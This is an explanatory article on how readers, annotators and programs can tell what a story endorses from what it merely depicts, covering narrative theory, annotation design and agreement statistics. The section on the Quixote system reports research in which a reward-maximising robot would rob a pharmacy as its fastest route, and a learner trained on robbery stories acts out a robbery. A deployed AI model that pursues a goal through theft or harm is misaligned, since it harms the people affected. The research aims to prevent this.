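# Telling endorsed behavior from depicted behavior in stories

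## What it means for a story to endorse what it depicts

Stories show people lying, stealing and hurting one another, but most storytellers who depict such behavior don't endorse it. Readers usually distinguish what a story depicts from what it endorses without noticing. This distinction became a technical problem when researchers began using stories to teach human values to artificial intelligence, because a program that learns from everything in a story picks up the bad behavior along with the good. Literary theorists and philosophers of art had already worked on the same problem for decades under other names, and much of their vocabulary applies here.

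An invented story of four sentences is enough to show the difficulty:

> Ana, a kind and hard-working clerk, forges her employer's signature to free a neighbour who was jailed by mistake. The neighbour comes home. Ana is never found out and is promoted in the spring. She sleeps well that year, better than she has a right to.

It is unclear whether this story endorses forgery. Ana is kind, her crime frees an innocent person, nobody catches her, and she is then promoted, all of which suggest that it does. But the last seven words suggest that somebody thinks she did wrong, or at least that she should have lost some sleep over it, and it isn't obvious who that is. The answer also depends on how the act is described. A reader could take the story to favor forging a signature to free the wrongly jailed without finding any support in it for forging cheques.

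*Depicted behavior* is anything a character does in a story, regardless of how the story presents it. *Endorsed behavior* is behavior that a named party, the *endorser*, presents or judges as right. The Ana story depicts forgery, since its first sentence reports it, but we can't say whether the forgery is also endorsed until we name the endorser. Behavior that isn't endorsed isn't necessarily condemned, because often nobody judges it at all. Annotators need a rule for those cases too.

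### Whose approval?

At least five parties could be doing the endorsing, and they can disagree about the same act.

| Endorser | Who or what that is | The forgery, from that side |
|---|---|---|
| Character | A person inside the story | Ana sleeps well, so she seems at peace with it |
| Narrator | The voice that tells the story | Warm toward Ana, with a possible reproach at the end |
| Implied author | The set of values a reader infers behind the whole text | The plot leans toward approval: the forgery works and Ana pays nothing for it |
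| Living author | The person who wrote the text | Unknown; the writer could prosecute forgers for a living |
| Community | A group of readers who judge the act | Divided, probably, with employers less forgiving |

A character's approval of an act is the weakest evidence that the story endorses it, since villains often approve of what they do. A narrator's approval is stronger evidence. *The Rhetoric of Fiction* (Booth, 1983) begins with the Book of Job, whose opening line calls Job "perfect and upright". If a friend described another friend that way, we would allow for the friend's bias. We accept the narrator's judgment of Job without question because the rest of the story makes no sense otherwise.

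Some narrators don't earn that trust, because they boast or lie, or because the rest of the work undercuts their values. In the first edition of his book, in 1961, the American literary critic Wayne Booth used the term *implied author* for the source of the values against which a reader measures such a narrator. The dictionary portal Sõnaveeb quotes his short definition, "the sum of his own choices", and adds that a reader who works out a text's norms can tell which character traits the text favors. The University of Hamburg's encyclopedia article *Implied Author* (2013) says that the signs of an implied author are in the text, in the choice of events, narrator and wording, but that each reader perceives and weighs those signs differently.

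A book's implied author is distinct from the person who wrote it. The implied authors of Tolstoy's late works are more extreme than Tolstoy, who was much less convinced of many of the ideas in them. Dostoevsky's late novels, by contrast, show a remarkable understanding of ideologies that he attacked as a journalist. Anyone who relies on his journalism to label what *The Brothers Karamazov* endorses will therefore get some of the labels wrong. According to the article, that novel even has two implied authors, one defending God's justice and the other undermining the defense.

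Critics have never agreed on whether the implied author is a useful concept. Some say that readers construct it and that nobody should treat it as a person. Tom Kindt and Hans-Harald Müller raise the objection most relevant to building a classifier, which is that neither Booth nor his followers have shown how to identify the implied author of a given text. This is a fair objection to the theory, but it can be treated as a measurement problem by asking a number of readers and counting how often they agree. Susan Lanser, a narrative theorist who calls herself an agnostic on the matter, similarly recommends testing how readers form a sense of the author instead of debating it further.

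### A test from the philosophy of art

Saying that "a story endorses" something is shorthand, since only people approve of things. Philosophers of art have tried to explain what the shorthand means. Berys Gaut did so in a 1998 essay defending ethicism, the view that a work is aesthetically worse to the extent that it manifests reprehensible attitudes. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethical Criticism of Art* discusses ethicism alongside its rivals. One can reject ethicism and still use Gaut's account of what it is for a work to have an attitude.

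A work describes events and also *prescribes* responses to them, which is Gaut's term for calling on the audience to feel a certain way. Loud atonal music in a horror film calls for fear, and *Jane Eyre* calls on readers to want things to go well for Jane. A work endorses an attitude when it calls on its audience to share it. A teaching outline of the essay, College of Charleston's *Gaut, The Ethical Criticism of Art*, applies this to evil characters. A work can describe Satan without taking an immoral attitude toward him, whereas Sade's *Juliette* both depicts sexual torture and invites the reader to find it arousing and funny. The outline also shows that a stated moral can be misleading. If a novel claims to condemn the sexual acts it describes but dwells on them in a prying way, the attitude it actually expresses is titillation.

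In *Fatal Prescription*, the philosopher Nils-Hennes Stear makes the good objection that "prescribe" conflates trying to *elicit* a response with *endorsing* it. A horror comedy tries to get a laugh out of a decapitation, but it doesn't follow that anyone involved thinks real decapitations are funny. Some works even elicit a bad response on purpose, getting the audience to laugh at suffering so that it will then feel ashamed. On a simple reading of Gaut's test, all of these works would count as endorsing cruelty.

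The reply is to narrow the test using Stear's criterion that a work endorses a response when it presents that response as appropriate to *actual* things relevantly like the ones depicted. Käthe Kollwitz's lithograph of a dying child and a helpless family calls for sympathy with the people in the picture and with real people in the same state. To borrow a word from the philosopher Tamar Gendler, viewers are meant to "export" their response from the picture to the world. Gaut's view can accommodate this, since one of his own examples involves export. He imagines a version of the film *Fargo* that lingers lovingly over a dismemberment, so that viewers would have reason to think the film was meant to make them see real murder as fun.

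The narrower test is better but harder to apply. Stear points out that a very subtle satire of an attitude could be indistinguishable from an endorsement of it, with only the authors' intentions separating the two works. Neither a careful reader nor a program could tell them apart from the text alone.

Ana's story is plainly meant to make readers like her and feel glad when the neighbour comes home. That gladness alone is weak evidence of endorsement, since audiences also root for bank robbers in heist films. But the setting is ordinary and this kind of injustice really happens, so export is more plausible here than in a horror comedy. The story's four sentences support little more than the most defensible reading, which is that the values behind the text favor the rescue, include some unease about Ana's untroubled conscience, and leave open whether forgery is acceptable in general.

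### Why it matters for AI that learns from stories

Programmers can't write down everything that people value. As a way around this, Mark Riedl and Brent Harrison of Georgia Tech hypothesized in *Using stories to teach human values to artificial agents* (2016) that an AI able to read and understand stories could learn the values that a culture holds tacitly. In *Computational Narrative Intelligence* (2016), Riedl explains the motive by saying that humanity comes without a user manual and that the collected fiction of its cultures could serve as one.

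The Quixote system turned a set of stories about a task into a *reward signal*, the score that a trial-and-error learner tries to maximize. Georgia Tech's announcement, *Using Stories to Teach Human Values to Artificial Agents* (2016), gives the example of a robot sent to fetch a prescription as fast as possible. The fastest way is to rob the pharmacy. With rewards from stories, the robot scores higher by waiting in line and paying, because it earns reward for acting like the protagonist and not like the antagonist.

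In *Learning From Stories*, Harrison and Riedl (2016) tested a case in which the protagonist is a robber. They wanted an easy way to train believable characters for games and simulations, so they gave the Quixote system 60 short stories in which crowd workers described how they thought a bank robbery would go. Any action that moved the plot forward earned a base reward of 2, weighted by how closely it matched the wording of the stories, and every other action received a penalty of 1. Pulling the gun and arresting the gunman were therefore both rewarded as progress. When the researchers matched actions to plot events by hand, the system learned to act out a robbery from the stories. In one run with automatic matching, the software failed to link the police to any plot event, and the learned sequence included no police.

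Quixote learned the behavior its stories depicted, as its designers intended. In the pharmacy case, the people who chose the stories supplied the approval. In remarks reproduced in a GreaterWrong post on the paper, Riedl acknowledged that Quixote had not learned a rule against stealing and "simply prefers to not steal" after emulating its stories.

Choosing stories by hand is not practical for a whole culture's fiction, so researchers assumed that a character's role indicates whether the story endorses what the character does. Riedl argued in a radio interview, Science Friday's *Storytelling Teaches Robots Right and Wrong* (2016), that writers can't help putting the values they cherish into their protagonists. In *Learning Norms from Stories* (2019), Frazier, Al Nahian and colleagues added that antagonists regularly break a culture's norms, while protagonists often show the virtues it idealizes.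 They trained their classifiers on *Goofus & Gallant*, a children's comic strip that pairs a badly behaved boy with a well-behaved one.

A strip like that is designed so that the assumption holds. A reader who applied it to Ana would count forgery as virtuous because she is the only protagonist, and would overlook the final clause. "Often" and "regularly" rightly allow for exceptions, but they don't specify how often the rule fails in fiction for adults.

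Behavior that is *typical* (what people usually do) can also be confused with behavior that is *approved* (what people think one should do). Riedl notes that stories worth telling are outliers. A news report of a bank robbery, for example, includes what made that robbery unusual and leaves out what all robberies share. How often an act appears in stories is therefore a poor guide to how often people do it, and a worse guide to whether they approve of it.

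### The signals a reader can use

Six kinds of evidence help show whether a story endorses what it depicts. The first is *narrator stance*, the approval or disapproval in the narrator's voice, as when the narrator calls Ana kind. The *consequence signal* is what happens to a character after an act, and here Ana's promotion counts as evidence that the story approves of the forgery. *Character valence* is how positively or negatively a story portrays someone, on a scale from villain to hero, and it supports the inference that an admired character's acts are admirable too. Some stories end in a *stated moral*, which the Ana story lacks. Reader reviews and other *community verdicts* record what people thought of a character or an act. One can also give the text to a *language model* and ask whether the story approves.

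### How to read the scores

Researchers test each of these signals by comparing a method's output with *gold labels*, the human judgments they treat as correct. These comparisons often use the same few statistics.

*Accuracy* is the share of labels a method gets right. It can mislead when one label is much more common than the other. Suppose human judges label 100 acts, 75 as endorsed and 25 as not endorsed. A program that ignores the stories and always answers "endorsed" has an accuracy of 0.75. This figure is the *majority baseline*, and a method's accuracy is hard to interpret without it.

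The *Matthews correlation coefficient* (MCC) corrects for this. Let TP be the endorsed acts that a method labels correctly, TN the non-endorsed acts it labels correctly, FP the non-endorsed acts it wrongly calls endorsed, and FN the endorsed acts it misses. Then

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

A perfect method scores 1, a method that is always wrong scores −1, and random guessing scores near 0. For the program that always gives the same answer, the formula comes to zero divided by zero, which statisticians count as 0 by convention. A second program that gets 60 of the 75 endorsed acts right and 15 of the other 25 also has an accuracy of 0.75, but its MCC is about 0.38 because it distinguishes endorsed acts from the others better than chance.

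Frazier and colleagues tested several models on events from *Plotto*, a writers' handbook of stock plots, asking whether each event was socially normal behavior. One of the older neural networks reached an accuracy of 0.737 but an MCC of only 0.064, where 0 is no better than chance. Working back from the paper's figures for precision (the share of flagged events that deserved the flag) and recall (the share of events deserving a flag that got one), a program that always gave the more common answer would have an accuracy of roughly 0.745, slightly better than the network's. A version of BERT, a language model from 2018, reached an accuracy of 0.838 on the same events, with an MCC of 0.544. The ten-point difference in accuracy badly understates how much better BERT did.

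Some methods produce a graded score instead of a yes or no, such as how heroic each character is. *Rank correlation* compares the order of two lists of scores and ignores the size of the scores. It runs from 1 (same order) through 0 (no relation) to −1 (reversed). If readers and a program rank five characters from villain to hero and differ only in swapping the top two, Spearman's rank correlation is 0.9. A program can therefore get a high correlation even if it rates every character as too heroic, as long as the order is right.

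*Agreement coefficients* measure the gold labels themselves, by asking how far human annotators agree beyond what chance would produce. Cohen's kappa, for two annotators, is

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two people each label 80 of 100 acts as endorsed, and they give the same label to 80 of the 100. If they had labeled at random in those proportions, they would be expected to match on 68 acts (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68). Kappa corrects for this chance agreement, so it is only (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.38. Krippendorff's alpha also corrects for chance, and it works with more annotators, missing labels and graded scales. For both measures, 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

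Agreement between annotators can be low even when they work carefully. Hamilton, Wilkens and Piper (2025), in *NARRABENCH*, surveyed 78 tests of how well language models understand narrative and judged that the tests covered only about 27 percent of the relevant tasks well. They class a story's moral, and the intent behind telling it, as "perspectival", meaning that several answers can be right depending on the context. Two careful annotators may disagree about Ana because one has the narrator in mind and the other is thinking of what the neighbours would say.

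## Defining the labels and collecting human judgments

With a good label sheet, annotators who disagree about Ana are answering the same question. The designer has to choose, in this order, whose approval to record, what that approval applies to, which answers to offer, how to word the question, how much of the story to show, and how many people to ask.

### Whose approval, and of what

Each question on the sheet should name one endorser. The narrator is the easiest to work with, because annotators can point to the words that express the judgment. The implied author suits a study of the values behind a whole text, but annotators then have to weigh plot, tone and choice of narrator against one another, and they will probably agree less often. To learn what people think of an act, designers should ask about the community, and the story then only supplies the example. Designers should leave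 the living author out unless they have evidence from outside the text.

The next choice is the target, which can be an act, a character or the whole work. In *CharMoral*, Bae, Cho and colleagues (2025) asked people to judge single acts by film characters, whereas in *Probing Narrative Morals*, Mitran, Wu and Piper (2025) asked about a folktale character's actions across an entire story. Characters can change over that span. In one folktale, a spoiled princess banishes her parents, then learns compassion and earns a reunion with them. Five trained annotators rated how far her actions exhibit the importance of responsibility to others, and they answered 5, 1, 3, 3 and 3 on a five-point scale. Each of them could defend their answer, depending on which half of the story they had in mind.

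Labels for single acts avoid this problem, and researchers can still combine them later to describe a character. Labels for whole works take the least work to collect but give the least information, since a novel may present one theft as right and another as wrong.

The description of the act should also be neutral, because a word like *forges* can imply a judgment by making the act sound like a crime. Annotators for *NoRA* (2026), a test of moral reasoning about scenes filmed from a first-person view, had to list the facts of a scene before drawing any conclusions, and their instructions were to avoid words such as "rude" or "irresponsible" in that list. By the same rule, the sheet should say that Ana "signs her employer's name without permission" instead of "forges" it. It should keep the story's own wording next to the neutral description, since the narrator's choice of *forges* may itself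 be a sign of disapproval.

### Four possible answers

A scale that offers only "right" and "wrong" forces annotators to invent verdicts, since stories leave a great deal unjudged. Four answers cover the usual cases:

- *Endorsed*: the endorser presents the target as right or admirable.
- *Condemned*: the endorser presents it as wrong.
- *Left open*: the endorser raises the question of whether it is right and doesn't settle it.
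- *Not addressed*: the endorser reports it and passes no judgment.

Many scales merge the last two labels into a neutral midpoint, but they mean different things. A novel can examine a mercy killing at length and leave open whether it was right, while a thriller whose hero drives through a red light probably doesn't address whether that was right. A program that treats both as mild approval will learn something false from each.

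Published scales have also combined distinct cases. Bae and colleagues offered only "moral" and "immoral". On the folktale scale, the lowest score covers both characters who give no thought to a value and characters who act against it. Mitran and colleagues could tell the two apart only because their questionnaire also included direct questions about violations such as causing harm or betraying someone.

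It helps to ask annotators first whether the endorser judges the act at all, and then which way the judgment goes. The second answer can use an ordered scale from "condemned" through "left open" to "endorsed", with "not addressed" kept off the scale. Annotators should record how sure they are in a separate column, so that their own uncertainty isn't confused with a story that leaves the judgment open.

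Here is a completed sheet for the Ana story, with two endorsers.

| Target | Narrator | Implied author | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act: Ana signs her employer's name without permission | Condemned, mildly (unsure) | Left open | The closing reproach, against a rescue that works and costs her nothing |
| Motive: to free someone jailed by mistake | Not addressed | Endorsed | The narrator states the aim without comment; the neighbour comes home |
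| Character: Ana | Endorsed | Endorsed | "Kind and hard-working"; her promotion |
| Her untroubled sleep | Condemned, mildly | Condemned, mildly | "Better than she has a right to" |

In the narrator's column, the act, the motive and the character get three different labels. The label for the act is the least certain. The reproach is about how well Ana sleeps, and it counts against the forgery only because an innocent person would have every right to sleep well. Another annotator could fairly write "left open" there. If there were a single box for the whole story, both annotators might have written "endorsed", and their disagreement about the forgery would have gone unrecorded.

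### Three questions that sound alike

The questions "Is this act wrong?", "Does the story present it as wrong?" and "Is this what people usually do?" collect different data. The first is about the annotator's own morality, so its answers describe a community of readers, while the second is about the implied author. Most readers would call the torture in Sade's *Juliette* wrong, but the book presents it as something to enjoy. If a project used their answers to the first question as labels for the second, it would wrongly record *Juliette* as condemning torture.

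The third question is about frequency, which is separate from approval. Driving slightly over the speed limit is typical, though plenty of drivers who do it would not defend it, and giving a kidney to a stranger is rare but widely admired. Frequency and approval are easy to confuse in English because "expected" can mean either likely or required. *NormBank* (2023), a collection of social norms for particular situations, defines its label "expected" as "required by duty or anticipated with high probability". This suited its purpose of describing regularities in social life, but the label can't serve as evidence of approval. *Social Chemistry 101* (2020) asked annotators to split rules of thumb into an action and a judgment. In its examples, the judgment on caring for the elderly is "it's good", and on finding the holidays difficult while grieving it is "expected". The second judgment is a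 prediction about grief and does not express approval.

The wording of the question matters even when everyone agrees on the rule. In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) invented four simple codes covering dress, school meals, pets in apartment buildings and online comments. Each code banned three features. One group of participants said which of these features each item had, without being told about any rule, and the researchers counted any banned feature as a violation. A second group read the rule and said whether each item broke it. Each group gave 20 judgments on each of 2,000 items per code.

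The two groups' results differed, so judging involves more than finding the facts and applying the rule. Under all four codes, the factual questions produced more violations. The share of people whose answers amounted to a violation was about 10 percentage points higher on average for clothing and comments, and about 20 points higher for meals and pets. Telling the first group what setting the items were for did not close the gap. Models trained on the factual labels also found more violations than human judges did.

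The same shortcut could be used with stories by asking annotators only whether Ana deceives her employer, then having a program apply the rule that deceit is wrong. The evidence suggests that the resulting labels would be harsher than the judgments of people asked directly whether she did wrong. The experiment used photographs and forum comments, so the size of the gap for fiction is unknown, and it didn't test what a story presents as wrong. Its results are still a good reason to ask annotators the actual question instead of deriving the answer from facts.

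For Ana, that question might read: "According to the narrator, was it right for Ana to sign her employer's name? Answer from the text, even if you disagree with it. Which words or events led you to your answer?"

### Keeping the author's view apart from the reader's

Allein, Truşcă and Moens (2023) gave annotators an instruction of this kind in *Interpretation modeling*. They took sentences from a Reddit forum where people post their opinions and invite others to change their minds. In a first round, annotators marked the people mentioned in each sentence and said whether the author implied anything about their character. The guidelines told them to record what the author seemed to imply and not to confuse it with what readers or other people mentioned in the text believed. The form underlined the words "the author" as a reminder. Of 6,820 sentences, 2,018 passed this round.

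At least five people then annotated each of those sentences. They rated their own attitude toward the author from very negative to very positive and rewrote the sentence to make its hidden message explicit. For each person mentioned, they said whether the author implied a character trait. If so, they named the trait and marked whether society regards it as good or bad.

Agreement was low. All the annotators saw at least one judgment in only 291 of the 2,018 sentences, or 14.42 percent, even though the first round had selected the sentences for containing one. But unanimity is a strict standard. If five people each independently had a 68 percent chance of seeing a judgment, all five would see one about 14.5 percent of the time. Krippendorff's alpha for whether the implied traits were good or bad was 0.354.

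In one sentence, a writer accused South Africa's governing party, the ANC, of putting Marxist policies ahead of building the country. One reader thought the writer supported apartheid, while another thought the writer was remarking that the country had given importance to socio-economic policies.

Some of the disagreement probably comes from the design of the task. In each row of the sheet, annotators write down a trait that the author implies, then rate it by society's view instead of the author's. If an author praises a politician for being ruthless, a careful annotator will write "ruthless" and then "bad", and the data won't show that the author approved. The annotators also named the traits themselves, so two people who disagreed about "good" or "bad" may have been rating different traits.

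The qualification tests checked whether annotators could mark people correctly and apply a scheme of virtues and vices, but not whether they could separate the author's view from their own. Allein and colleagues report that readers' attitudes to the author seemed to affect their interpretations even when the readers agreed on whether a trait was good. Asking for the reader's own attitude is still worth copying, because it lets annotators record their opinion separately and lets the researcher check whether it affected their other answers. Asking that question last would reduce the risk of priming them.

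The researchers also trained two older language models, GPT-2 and T5, to write interpretations. T5 scored about 32 out of 100 for word overlap with human interpretations, compared with about 8 for GPT-2. Two assessors examined 361 sentences written by a version of T5 and found that most differed in meaning from the originals, though 7 to 13 percent were exact copies and about 18 percent were paraphrases. The diversity of the model's interpretations of a sentence was only weakly correlated with the diversity of the human ones (0.16, not statistically significant). The models also received the readers' attitudes and moral judgments as input, so their scores measure how well they could put a given reading into words, not whether they could work out what an author approves of.

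### How much of the story, and how many readers

Annotators who saw only the first three sentences about Ana would not see the reproach at the end, and most would label the forgery as endorsed. Context also mattered in a study by Bae and colleagues, where a classifier matched human verdicts on 64 percent of acts when it saw only the act, and on 92 percent when it also saw the situation, intention and consequence. The comparison covered only 50 acts, so the difference is 14 acts.

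Annotators should therefore read short stories whole. For a novel, the usual compromise is to give them a passage and a summary of the rest, but a summary can contain its writer's own judgments. Someone who writes "she cruelly abandons him" has already made part of the judgment that annotators are supposed to make. Summaries need the same neutral wording as the act descriptions. Annotators for *NoRA* also listed missing facts that could change the decision, which would be useful for excerpts too. For Ana, one such fact would be whether anyone else took the blame.

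The one good reason to hide the ending is to test the consequence signal. One group can label the act before learning its outcome, and another group can label it after. The difference between the two groups' labels shows how much the outcome changed their reading.

The right number of annotators depends on how evenly readers are split. Suppose 90 percent of all readers would say that a story endorses an act. A majority vote among five randomly chosen readers will then match the view of most readers about 99 percent of the time. If only 60 percent would say so, a panel of five will reach the opposite verdict almost a third of the time, and a panel of nine will do so 27 percent of the time. Small panels are therefore adequate for easy items but unreliable for contested ones, which are often the items of interest in fiction.

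Comparing two systems can require even more annotators. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) examined how to split a budget between more items and more raters to get a reliable significance test. When the analysis accounted for each rater's habits across items, the best number of raters per item rose from 40 to 100 on one dataset and from 9 to 20 on a set of toxicity ratings. Few literary projects could afford that for every item. A workable plan is to assign five annotators to every item and 20 or more to a random subset, which will show how much the smaller panels miss.

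### What an agreement of about 0.5 allows

Agreement among annotators in this field tends to be moderate. In *The Goofus & Gallant Story Corpus for Practical Value Alignment*, Al Nahian, Tasrin and colleagues (2025) asked crowd workers which social principles a comic-strip act upheld or violated. The table shows their result alongside those of the other three studies. Fleiss' kappa is a version of kappa for more than two annotators.

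| Study | What people judged | Annotators per item | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Al Nahian and colleagues | Which of 27 principles a comic-strip act upholds or violates | 3 crowd workers | Fleiss' kappa 0.54 |
| Bae and colleagues | Whether a film character's act is moral or immoral | 9 graduate students | Fleiss' kappa 0.55 |
| Mitran and colleagues | How far moral values apply to a folktale character's actions | 5 trained undergraduates | Alpha 0.44 |
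| Allein and colleagues | Whether society sees an implied trait as good or bad | At least 5 crowd workers | Alpha 0.35 |

Ranking the studies by the last column would be misleading. The two kappas are almost identical, but one task offered 27 answers and the other offered two. If annotators gave one answer each and used all the answers equally often, a kappa of 0.55 with two answers would mean that a pair of annotators matched about 78 percent of the time, while a kappa of 0.54 with 27 answers would mean that they matched about 56 percent of the time. The second percentage is lower because annotators would rarely match by chance with so many answers.

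None of the four figures measures agreement on whether a story endorses an act. Mitran and colleagues came closest with a separate question about how positively the story portrayed the character. The average correlation between pairs of annotators was 0.70 on that question, compared with 0.37 on questions about purity, which covered cruelty and adherence to moral or religious codes. This is encouraging because it suggests that readers can agree more easily on the attitude a text conveys than on its characters' moral categories. However, the stories were folktales, where heroes and villains are easy to tell apart.

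With agreement near 0.5, a single person's label is weak evidence about any one item, but an average over several people can be much better. A standard formula from test theory, the Spearman-Brown formula, estimates the reliability of an average of *k* raters from the agreement *r* between single raters:

reliability = *k* × *r* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

With five raters and an agreement of 0.44, the formula gives a reliability of about 0.80 for their average rating, which is good enough to compare methods over hundreds of items. The formula assumes that each rater's answer is the shared answer plus some random error. If the raters split into two groups that read a story differently, averaging their answers gives a position that neither group holds.

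A single agreement figure for a whole dataset can also hide where raters disagree. He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, sorted items from three software-engineering datasets by how closely human raters agreed. In one dataset, six people rated the notes that programmers attach to code changes. Nearly half of the items fell into the low-agreement group, where alpha was only 0.24 to 0.40.

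He and colleagues also explain how a language model can seem to outperform people at such tasks when it doesn't. Researchers usually compare the model with the median of the human ratings, which smooths out individual quirks, but they compare each human with other individuals, whose quirks remain. A fairer test compares each person with the median of the others. On this test, the best model from each original study scored below the human baseline overall, and three leading models of 2026 brought no consistent improvement. Sorting items by how much the raters disagreed also skews the comparison, because on the high-disagreement items those raters look worse than anyone whose ratings weren't used in the sorting. On contested summaries of code, a human put in the model's place showed the same apparent advantage.

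The held-out test needs at least four raters per item to work properly. A stricter check, which uses one group of raters to sort the items and another to score them, needs six. A project that hopes to show that a program can detect endorsement as well as people do should plan for this many raters from the start.

### One label or the whole spread

Annotators will disagree about many items. *Bridging the Gap* (2025) distinguishes three ways to give their labels to a model: as one combined label per item, as each annotator's separate label, or as a probability distribution over the possible labels.

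The combined label usually comes from a majority vote, which is simple, removes careless errors, and gives the single right answer that scores such as accuracy and MCC need. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) notes that a vote can also give more weight to annotators with a better record. Belay, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, accept majority voting for objective tasks such as tagging parts of speech, where even one annotator may be enough. Al Nahian and colleagues found that their annotators often chose different principles for the same act, since an act can involve several. This spread the examples too thinly for a model to learn from, so they turned to labels that a language model proposed and people checked.

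Majority voting treats every minority answer as an error. But Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2025) argue in *Distributions In, Distributions Out* that when annotators have legitimate reasons to disagree, the correct label is the spread of their answers. They trained otherwise identical classifiers on majority labels and on full spreads, using three datasets. On a dataset of inferences between sentences, with 100 annotators per item, training on spreads raised accuracy from 51.8 to 55.3 percent. On politeness ratings, the closest of the three to moral judgment, accuracy stayed at 52 percent. Training on spreads brought predictions closer to the human spread on all three datasets, by 32 percent on average. The politeness data had only 6.7 annotators per item, so the method doesn't require large panels.

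That 32 percent refers to *KL divergence*, which measures how far a predicted spread *q* is from the human spread *p*:

D = Σ *p* × ln(*p* / *q*), summed over the possible labels

Suppose five of ten readers say that the story leaves Ana's forgery open, four say it endorses the forgery and one says it condemns it. One program predicts 55, 35 and 10 percent for these labels, and another predicts 90, 5 and 5. If we score only against the readers' most common label, both programs are correct, because both put "left open" first. The divergence from the readers' judgments is about 0.006 for the first program and 0.61 for the second, which gives only 5 percent to the label that four readers chose.

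Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues (2025), in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*, ran a competition with two tasks, predicting the spread of answers and predicting each annotator's answer. For ordered scales, they scored predicted spreads with the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far along the scale a prediction would have to move to match the actual answers. It therefore penalizes mistaking "condemned" for "endorsed" more than mistaking it for "left open". Averaging the answers can hide disagreement. In one of their examples, four people rated how close two questions about aliens were in meaning, on a scale from −5 to 5, and answered −1, −3, 5 and 4. The mean of 1.25 suggests a slight similarity that none of them reported.

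Belay and colleagues tested a compromise between training on the majority vote and modeling every annotator separately, using 40 datasets in 18 languages. They measured how often each pair of annotators agreed, grouped people who tended to answer alike, and trained models on the groups' labels. This predicted labels better than either alternative. They scored the results against majority labels, so the gain shows that minority views help a model predict the majority label but doesn't show that the model represents those views well.

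Whether to keep one endorsement label or the full spread of annotators' judgments should depend on who is endorsing. If it is a community, the dataset should keep the spread, because a majority vote would discard facts about the readers such as "60 percent approve." If it is the narrator, there is sometimes a right answer. An annotator who says the narrator of the Book of Job disapproves of Job has misread the opening line, so outvoting that annotator loses nothing. If it is the implied author, readers have to infer that figure for themselves, so a persistent split between careful readers is a reason to treat the text as ambiguous, while a lone dissent may be a mistake.

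Votes alone don't show whether a disagreement comes from a slip or a real difference in judgment, but explanations can help. One dataset in the competition came from a project in which four annotators labeled 500 pairs of sentences and gave a reason for each label. In a second round, they judged whether each label and its reason were valid. A label that its own author later rejects is probably a mistake, while one that the others accept despite having chosen differently is a legitimate alternative. The evidence column on the Ana sheet allows the same check.

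Whatever form of label a project trains on, it should store every annotator's answer with an anonymous identifier, the exact question and the endorser that the question named. A project that keeps only the majority answer can't recover these records later.

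## Finding the narrator's judgments and whose voice they are in

The narrator's column on the Ana sheet is filled in on the assumption that the closing reproach comes from the narrator, but it could also be Ana's own thought. Stories contain many judgments like this with no stated speaker, so a program that treats every harsh word outside quotation marks as the narrator's opinion will make many mistakes.

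To identify a narrator's judgments, a reader has to find the passages that evaluate something and then decide whose opinion each one expresses. In the novel *War Work*, the sentence "Joe Bunch was awful" appears in the narration without quotation marks or a "she thought", but it expresses the opinion of Zoe, a character who has just lost her temper with Joe. A reader who skipped the second step would wrongly attribute the judgment to the narrator.

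### Tracking a character's point of view

Janyce Wiebe's *Tracking Point of View in Narrative* (1994) uses the sentence about Joe to explain an algorithm that works through third-person fiction sentence by sentence. The algorithm labels a sentence *objective* if it reports events or describes the scene, and *subjective* if it presents what a character thinks, feels or perceives. A subjective sentence can make a factual claim as well as express an opinion. In one novel, the flat statement "This was David's boy" refers to a girl, because the character looking at her has made a mistake.

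To work out whose thought a sentence presents, the algorithm tracks whose thoughts the story last presented, who has acted since, and where the paragraphs break. Under one rule, a sentence that mentions a mental state, such as wanting, knowing or fearing, normally takes the point of view of the person in that state, unless it also contains a word of doubt or evaluation that lies outside the content of the mental state.

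A sentence from Madeleine L'Engle's *Many Waters* illustrates the exception. The story has been following the point of view of the twins Sandy and Dennys, who have fallen behind their guide: "Japheth, evidently realizing that they were no longer behind him, turned around".

1. "Realizing" describes a mental state, and Japheth is the person in it, so he is the first candidate.
2. "Evidently" marks a guess based on outward signs. The guess is about whether Japheth realizes something, and people don't usually have to guess that about themselves.
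3. The algorithm therefore rejects Japheth and returns to the last characters whose point of view the story took, Sandy and Dennys.

The word's position determines who the algorithm attributes the sentence to. In another example, a man named Johnnie Martin cannot believe he is seeing "that old bag's" eyes sparkle with disgust at him. The insult is part of what Johnnie cannot believe, so the algorithm attributes the sentence to him.

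Wiebe tested the algorithm on 450 units of text, mostly sentences, from each of two novels, the western *Lonesome Dove* and the children's book *The Magic of the Glits*. It made mistakes that were not caused by earlier ones on 6 percent of the units from *Lonesome Dove* and 8 percent from the children's book. Counting the later mistakes that these caused, the total was 12 percent for each book. The algorithm had no trouble with simple lines of dialogue, which made up 28 percent of the *Lonesome Dove* sample and 51 percent of the other. Without those lines, the rates of mistakes not caused by earlier ones were about 8 percent and 15 percent. In *Lonesome Dove*, the algorithm mislabeled 9 of the 36 sentences where the point of view shifted to a different character.

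Wiebe supplied the grammatical features of each sentence by hand and graded the algorithm's output against her own readings. She also left out stories whose narrators comment in their own voice, along with folktales and parables. The algorithm can identify an opinion as Zoe's, but not as the narrator's. It is useful here because it separates out the characters' judgments, so that a reader or another program can look for the narrator's in what is left.

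### One sentence, two voices

*Free indirect discourse* is narration that reports a character's thoughts without quotation marks or "she thought". It usually keeps the narrator's past tense and third person, while the opinions and much of the wording are the character's. Jane Austen's *Emma*, for example, turns the thought "How am I to bear the change?" into "How was she to bear the change?"

This question, which may or may not be Emma's, arises because her governess has married and moved half a mile away. The passage then says Emma was aware that "great must be the difference" between having a friend nearby and having her in the house. It adds that Emma is in danger of "intellectual solitude", and that her father, though she loves him, "was no companion for her".

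*Case Study* (2023), which describes a Tübingen University class that annotated the word "must" throughout the novel, explains both ways to read this. If the voice is the narrator's, Emma really is lonely, but if it is Emma's, we learn only that she thinks she is. Likewise, if the remark about her father comes from the narrator, it is a judgment on Mr. Woodhouse that readers should probably accept, but if it comes from Emma, it may tell us more about her than about him.

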